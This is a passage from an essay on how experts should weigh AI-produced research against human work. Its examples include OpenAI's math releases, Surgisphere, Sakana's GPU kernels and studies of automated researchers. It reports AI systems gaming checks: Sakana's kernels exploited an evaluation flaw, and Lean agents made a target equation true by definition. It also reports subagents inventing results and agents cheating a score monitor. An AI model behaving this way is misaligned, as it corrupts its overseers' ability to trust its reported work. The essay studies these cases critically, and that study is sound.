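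The three clean reviews were weak evidence because the reviewers may have had the same blind spots. Suppose each review misses a fatal error 30% of the time and never rejects a sound proof. If the reviews were independent, all three would miss the error 2.7% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 37 in favor of a sound proof. If they always missed the same errors, the ratio would be 3.3, the same as for a single review. OSVerify may have blind spots too, and a few successful cases aren't enough to estimate how often it misses an error or wrongly reports one.

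### How mathematicians discounted the October results

Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. All the manuscripts came from OpenAI, but Infobae reports that his concern is with the more than half that have no machine-checked proof in Lean. This matches the prediction about releasing formalised proofs.

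Other mathematicians also distinguished the manuscripts with Lean proofs from those without. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell says that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

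Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who was concerned about the writing, described some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. This is a discount on attention, like the one among employers who didn't open a résumé. But his remark also suggests that OpenAI's name made him more willing to read the manuscripts. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have binned it as a journal editor.

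The Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, its members pledge not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing. Its statement applied to the whole release, including the results with Lean proofs. The association was denying that the release advances mathematics, which someone can do while accepting that every theorem is true, so its statement was not necessarily a blanket discount.

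These quotations are weak evidence about how experts discount AI work. Journalists chose whom to call and which remarks to print, and they tend to prefer striking phrases to careful probabilities. Nobody asked the same mathematicians to judge the same manuscripts under a human name. Sutherland might be just as worried if a human team posted hundreds of unrefereed proofs in one day. The releases also differed in more than their Lean proofs. By October, OpenAI was using a different model, publishing far more papers and dealing with mathematicians who remembered September.

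Researchers could learn more by tracking how often mathematicians build on the October results, comparing those with and without Lean proofs within the same field and at similar importance. Xie (2026) has made a start in *What the Machine Invented* by recording the formalisation status and dependencies of 38 of the 372 groups. A comparison would have to allow for the fact that OpenAI may have formalised the easier or more important results first.

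Some mathematicians have asked whether it is fair to demand formal proofs only from AI. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, Timothy Chow said he first worried about a double standard, but reconsidered because mathematicians' loathing of AI-written proofs might lead them to value proof-checking software they had mostly ignored. A better reason for the difference is that a company whose system can formalise a long proof overnight loses little by doing so, while a mathematician working alone might lose years. As the tools spread, asking less of people will become harder to justify.

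### What the computer did not check

People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they wanted, and mistakes here can be hard to see. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents formalised part of a major result in quantum complexity theory. At one point the agents defined a quantity so that an equation they were supposed to prove was true by definition. Lean accepted the proof, even though it skipped the mathematics. The repair was to derive the equation from the original formula.

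When the team restored the intended statements, the number of "sorry" placeholders rose from one to as many as ten. The project had looked nearly finished partly because some of the statements were wrong. So a "sorry" count of zero, like the one OpenAI reported in August, doesn't by itself show that a formalisation's statements match the paper's.

Lean users raised this problem with an earlier Navier–Stokes claim, unrelated to OpenAI. In January, Tomas Skrivan wrote on Lean Zulip (2026) that the claim relied on a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem from a repository he remembered as mostly AI-generated and full of issues. He thought the formal version was wrong. His first objection was that it described a solution using a time T that was a real number, and therefore finite. The problem is far easier if a solution has to stay smooth only until some finite time, because mathematicians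 have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time. A computer could check a proof of that easier statement without finding an error.

The prose paper can also be wrong when the formal proof is right. If a model repairs a gap while it translates an argument into Lean, the repair may never reach the text that people read. A Lean check does not guarantee a correct proof in ordinary language, according to the subtitle of *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, a paper cited in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026). A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the prose therefore has to check it herself.

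James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians value proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere, so a reader may rate an unreadable proof lower without doubting that it is correct. That isn't a sign of prejudice if she would also rate an unreadable human proof lower. Xie tries to recover the methods by extracting lemmas and constructions from the October manuscripts first and leaving their validity for later study, so even a failed proof might yield something useful.

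### Solutions that already existed

A year before the October release, OpenAI made a claim about novelty that a Lean check could not have corrected. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reported that Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, had posted that GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom quickly called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

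Bloom could refute the claim within days because he knew what "open" meant on his site and could compare GPT-5's answers with the papers it had found.

Seven months later, Bloom judged another OpenAI result very differently. In May 2026 an unreleased model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the result. Mentat is a minor source, but OpenAI's August announcement also lists a paper by Bloom and three others among the research that followed from the disproof.

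Credit remained a problem even then. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says the model did not credit very similar ideas in the literature. She adds that this would be professional malpractice for a human who knew of them.

Bloom examined both of OpenAI's claims, publicly rejecting the first in October and later accepting the May result. A reviewer who discounted everything from a source that had misled people would have dismissed the May result too.

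## The record for unreleased data and costly replications

Bloom could check GPT-5's Erdős answers against published papers. A doctor reading a study of private patient records has no comparable way to check it, and a reviewer who would need months to repeat an experiment can check little more. Experts have sometimes trusted human work that was this hard to check far more than it deserved.

### Surgisphere's patient records

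On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study that reported harmful effects from hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19. The Scientist reported that the study relied on a large database owned by Surgisphere, a company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. The World Health Organization stopped recruiting patients to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial. It resumed recruitment after an independent safety board found no cause for concern, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The South China Morning Post reported that the pause lasted nine days.

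The WHO could sensibly pause recruitment without believing the paper. Even if it thought the finding had only a one-in-three chance of being right, a short pause would do less harm than giving patients a drug that might kill them. The pause also gave the safety board time to look for harm without needing Surgisphere's records.

Readers had ordinary reasons to trust the study. It had passed peer review at a famous journal, and Desai's co-authors worked at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, University Hospital Zurich and the University of Utah. But critics soon found warning signs in the text, such as the huge number of patients and the unusually complete information about them (Medical Xpress, 2020). The Guardian found that Surgisphere had only a few employees on LinkedIn, including a science fiction author and an adult model. More than a hundred scientists and clinicians signed an open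 letter asking for details of the data and for independent validation, according to Michigan Public (2020).

These signs made the claim less likely, but only the records could settle it. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) say in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they launched an independent review with Desai's consent. TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* reports that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full data set, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, citing client agreements and confidentiality. Confidentiality was a weak reason to refuse, because Desai, the company's founder, had agreed to the review. With the contracts and the data, the reviewers could have asked hospitals whether they had supplied any records and repeated the analysis.

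About two weeks after publication, the three co-authors retracted the paper, saying they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". On the same day, Mehra, Patel and their co-authors on a different study asked the *New England Journal of Medicine* to retract it. That study, on heart disease and COVID-19, also used Surgisphere data. The retractions established that nobody independent could confirm the patients were real, but not that anyone had invented them.

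In the second retraction, the authors admitted that not all of them had seen the raw data. The names of those who hadn't should have counted for less, because an author who hasn't seen the records can vouch for the reasoning but would sign whether or not the patients existed. Suppose readers start at a probability of 0.4 and treat three respected authors as independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. They end at 0.95. If none of the three has seen the records, the ratio for the data is 1 and readers should still be at 0.4.

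### The unnamed materials laboratory

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted a paper on AI in materials research. He said that an American company with over 1,000 researchers had introduced an AI tool. According to The Decoder's summary, he reported that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations.

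The paper convinced people well qualified to judge it. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor praised it, and Autor told the Wall Street Journal he was "floored", according to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also referred to it.

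On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the paper after a confidential review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy law and MIT policy prevent the university from saying what the review found. The repository that hosted the paper removed it because of concerns about the data and incomplete approval from the board that oversees research on people, according to The Atlantic.

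MIT has not published its findings, so outsiders still don't know what was wrong with the data. Anyone with access to the company could at least have checked whether it had introduced the tool and recorded the results that Toner-Rodgers described. That might have taken one phone call, but readers couldn't make it because he hadn't named the company. A journal editor could have asked him for the name in confidence.

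The paper's growing reputation added little evidence for its findings. Praise from an economist who had not inspected the data might show that the method was clever and the question important. A central bank that cites the paper has usually not inspected the data either. Readers who treated each endorsement as separate evidence were counting the same unchecked data several times.

When a claim can't be checked, any mistake readers make about the source's reliability carries over in full to their confidence in the claim. Suppose readers give a paper a 90% chance of being right because of its author's university, when papers of that kind on secret data are right only 60% of the time. Without a check, they are 30 points too confident. The strong check from the earlier example would cut that error to less than a point. Readers can trust a respected label too much for the same reason they can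 be right to doubt an AI label, which is that they have little except the source to go on. If they underestimate the AI system, their doubt will be as mistaken as the trust in Surgisphere was.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

An untested idea is a kind of uncheckable claim, because proposing it implies that it will work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid to have such ideas tested. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had blindly rated ideas for improving language models, some by human researchers and some by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned one of these ideas to each of 43 researchers to carry out, within the topics that researcher preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without learning which.

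The researchers each spent about 100 hours on experiments and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, also blind, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code.

| Score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
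| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started with significantly higher scores and ended with lower ones, but the final differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

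The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Once they could see the results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea relied partly on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others promised evaluations by human experts that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. The change probably lowered those ideas' scores, but when Si and colleagues left all six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

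The study is good evidence that a source label can be useful before anyone has tested an idea. Readers would have had to take 1.98 points off the early overall scores for AI ideas, but only 0.63 off those for human ideas, to match the later scores, and blind reviewers couldn't tell which ideas were which.

These results give readers good grounds to cancel the AI ideas' early lead, but only weak grounds to rank untested AI ideas below human ones. The early scores hardly predicted the later ones, with a correlation for the overall score of −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. In the formula for noisy signals, γ would be close to zero, so the best forecast for any idea would be the average for its source, which was 3.41 for AI and 3.97 for people. That 0.56-point difference could be due to chance. The correlations are also uncertain because there were so few ideas, and a true value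 of 0.3 for the AI ideas would be compatible with the data.

No ordinary reviewer could do this kind of check. Si and colleagues paid the researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, which came to about $2,660 per idea, not counting computing costs. Their reviewers spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each finished paper.

### AI attempts at unpublished questions

People ran all the experiments in that study, so it doesn't measure how well AI systems run their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents do all the research on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, but had not made public. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that developers can adjust by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.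 The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work using a conference review form. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections.

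The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have lowered the scores. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but say the papers were unambiguously poor. Several of the reviewers' complaints support that judgment, because readers can confirm them by looking at the papers. The personality paper had no charts in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15. In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", an objection that would apply equally to a human author.

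The agents also had an internal AI reviewer, which saw only the finished document and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. An outside AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Most of the internal reviewer's verdicts were "Weak Reject", milder than the human ones, and Kirgis and colleagues conclude that it was too generous. Some of the difference could instead come from human reviewers discounting the work because AI produced it, but the study has no blind human ratings to test this.

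The agents' main faults were that they dropped promising hypotheses after small tests and then drew broad conclusions from the failures. A reader of Surgisphere's papers would look for misreporting instead, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a finding look better. Subagents, the helpers to which the main agent delegated tasks, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The agents also supplied a script that reproduced all their results. A reviewer who ran it could have confirmed every number without noticing that the broad conclusions rested on small tests, so easy access to code does little to help reviewers check claims that go beyond the code's output.

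Finding such faults can take more knowledge than an ordinary reviewer has. The original authors had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a conference reviewer could establish in a few hours whether an AI-generated finding is correct, new and useful. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Other experts can check the verdict on the personality paper because Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's work. They withheld the alarm paper and its detailed logs to protect the original authors, whose own paper is not yet public. An honest claimant could face the same obstacle, so the withholding is little reason for suspicion. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

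### Sakana's GPU code

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the basic calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). Sakana claimed that some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It had released the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them.

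The claim lasted only days. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported on 24 February that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the test. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologised. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that preliminary results put the real speedup closer to 10–100%, which would make the code at most about twice as fast.

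Critics could reject Sakana's original figure without having an opinion about AI systems, and they did so despite Sakana's good reputation. Outsiders needed only days, whereas roughly six months passed between Toner-Rodgers's paper and MIT's statement, even though the materials study had far more prominent readers.

Sakana had run its own check, and the false kernels had passed it. A system that generates many candidates and keeps the best scorer will tend to find any flaw in the test. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 exploits a flaw and appears 100 times faster, while valid ones are at most twice as fast. If the system tries 1,000 kernels, the winner is a false one 63% of the time. With 5,000, that rises to 99%. A reviewer told that the winning program passed the developer's test should therefore ask how many programs the system tried.

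Fixing the test took longer than exposing its flaw. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, published in September 2025, gives examples of kernels that pass the checks in KernelBench, a public set of test problems, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It proposes a stricter test.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language (2026)* uses Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that Sakana had recorded as correct, and moved to the next fastest if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. But they used Sakana's reported speeds instead of running the kernels themselves. Later researchers may take part of a claim on trust even when they could check it.

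### Safety findings from automated researchers

AI companies may soon rely on AI systems to make other AI systems safer, and outsiders will have to judge claims about that work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes several such claims, some much easier to check than others. The paper covers ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. A separate program scored the results on safety benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to improve their methods for up to 48 hours.

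For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

| Claim | What an outsider would need | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A method improves a small open model's benchmark scores | The public benchmarks, the method's code, a GPU and about half an hour of training | Whether the benchmarks capture the behaviour that matters |
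| Agents can find such methods without human guidance | Up to 240 agent-hours for each failure, plus GPUs | How much the results vary between searches |
| A similar approach nearly matches Anthropic's own safety training | An unreleased early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Whether the result holds for other models |
| The monitor caught the agents' cheating | Full records of 1,601 attempts | Cheating that the records don't reveal |
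| The trained models have no unknown failures | No available test | Nearly everything |

An outsider who has rerun a winning method on the same open model has almost no reason to discount its score just because an AI system invented the method. Repeating the search is harder but still feasible. Chen and colleagues put model use at $4 an hour, so 240 agent-hours cost $960 for each failure, excluding GPUs.

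Their comparison with human researchers needs more care. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. But the people had at most eight hours and no chance to revise after seeing results, while the AI score was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the luckiest would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An outsider could remove the luck by retraining the winner several times, but that wouldn't make the contest equal.

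Outsiders can't rerun the result closest to real use. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders can audit the released model with Petri, the open-source auditing tool, but they can't confirm the 65% without the early version, which Anthropic holds.

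The study used an Anthropic model to do the work on an Anthropic model, and two of its three authors are affiliated with the company. Readers have reason to be cautious, and they would have the same reason if Anthropic's staff had written the training data by hand. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by letting an independent auditor train and score the early version.

The cheating figures depend on a monitor that outsiders would have to trust. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on each flagged attempt, so it may share blind spots with the agents. If the monitor catches 80% of cheating, about 10 of the attempts it cleared were cheats. If it catches 20%, about 156 were,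 or one in ten. Planting known cheats among the attempts would give a rough estimate of the detection rate.

Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a weakness of the whole approach and don't claim that their trained models are free of them. Agents can't improve a score that nobody has defined. If an audit would recognise a rare failure, testing can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. For example, if 3,000 independent tests find no case, the failure probably occurs in fewer than one test in 1,000. But if the audit wouldn't recognise the failure, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the failure exists, so no number of tests can provide evidence that it is absent.

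A human safety team that promised no unknown failures would deserve as much doubt as an AI system that did. Nobody can check such promises until the failures appear, so neither people nor AI systems have a track record from which a reviewer could calculate a discount.

Researchers with enough computing power could close some of the other gaps. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they checked for damage only to mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following.

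### How far these cases support a base rate

A reviewer can't use these cases to estimate what share of AI research is right. Surgisphere and Toner-Rodgers are famous because their papers were discredited. To calculate a failure rate, a reviewer would also need to know how many studies on private data are sound and how many are bad but unexposed. Sakana's case is also unrepresentative, because people are likely to test a claimed hundredfold speed-up, while a false claim of 5% might have gone undetected.

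The planned studies avoid that problem but are small or narrow. Two rejections out of two are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. Kirgis and colleagues also chose the questions themselves, and they disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Si and colleagues tested more ideas, but all of them were about prompting language models.

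The choice of task seems to matter at least as much as the AI-generated label. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the two rejected papers and also the successful training methods for ten alignment failures. In the alignment study it had a score to improve and could try again after every result, while in the open-ended study it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. The studies also used different standards of success, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the task matters. But a reviewer who applied one base rate to everything from Opus 4.8 would probably be too harsh on the training methods and too generous to the open-ended papers.

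Even a record for one model and one kind of task may not hold for a newer model or different settings. Si and colleagues' ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much older than Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without its extended reasoning, and the resulting papers were too poor to send to the original authors for review.

To estimate a useful base rate, researchers would need to sample claims at random from one version of a system, before anyone knew which were true, and publish every result. A sample of fifty claims would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If each claim took as much work to check as one of Si and colleagues' ideas, the checks would cost about $133,000, not counting computing and reviews. Si and colleagues allowed three months for each project, and a developer could replace the model in that time.
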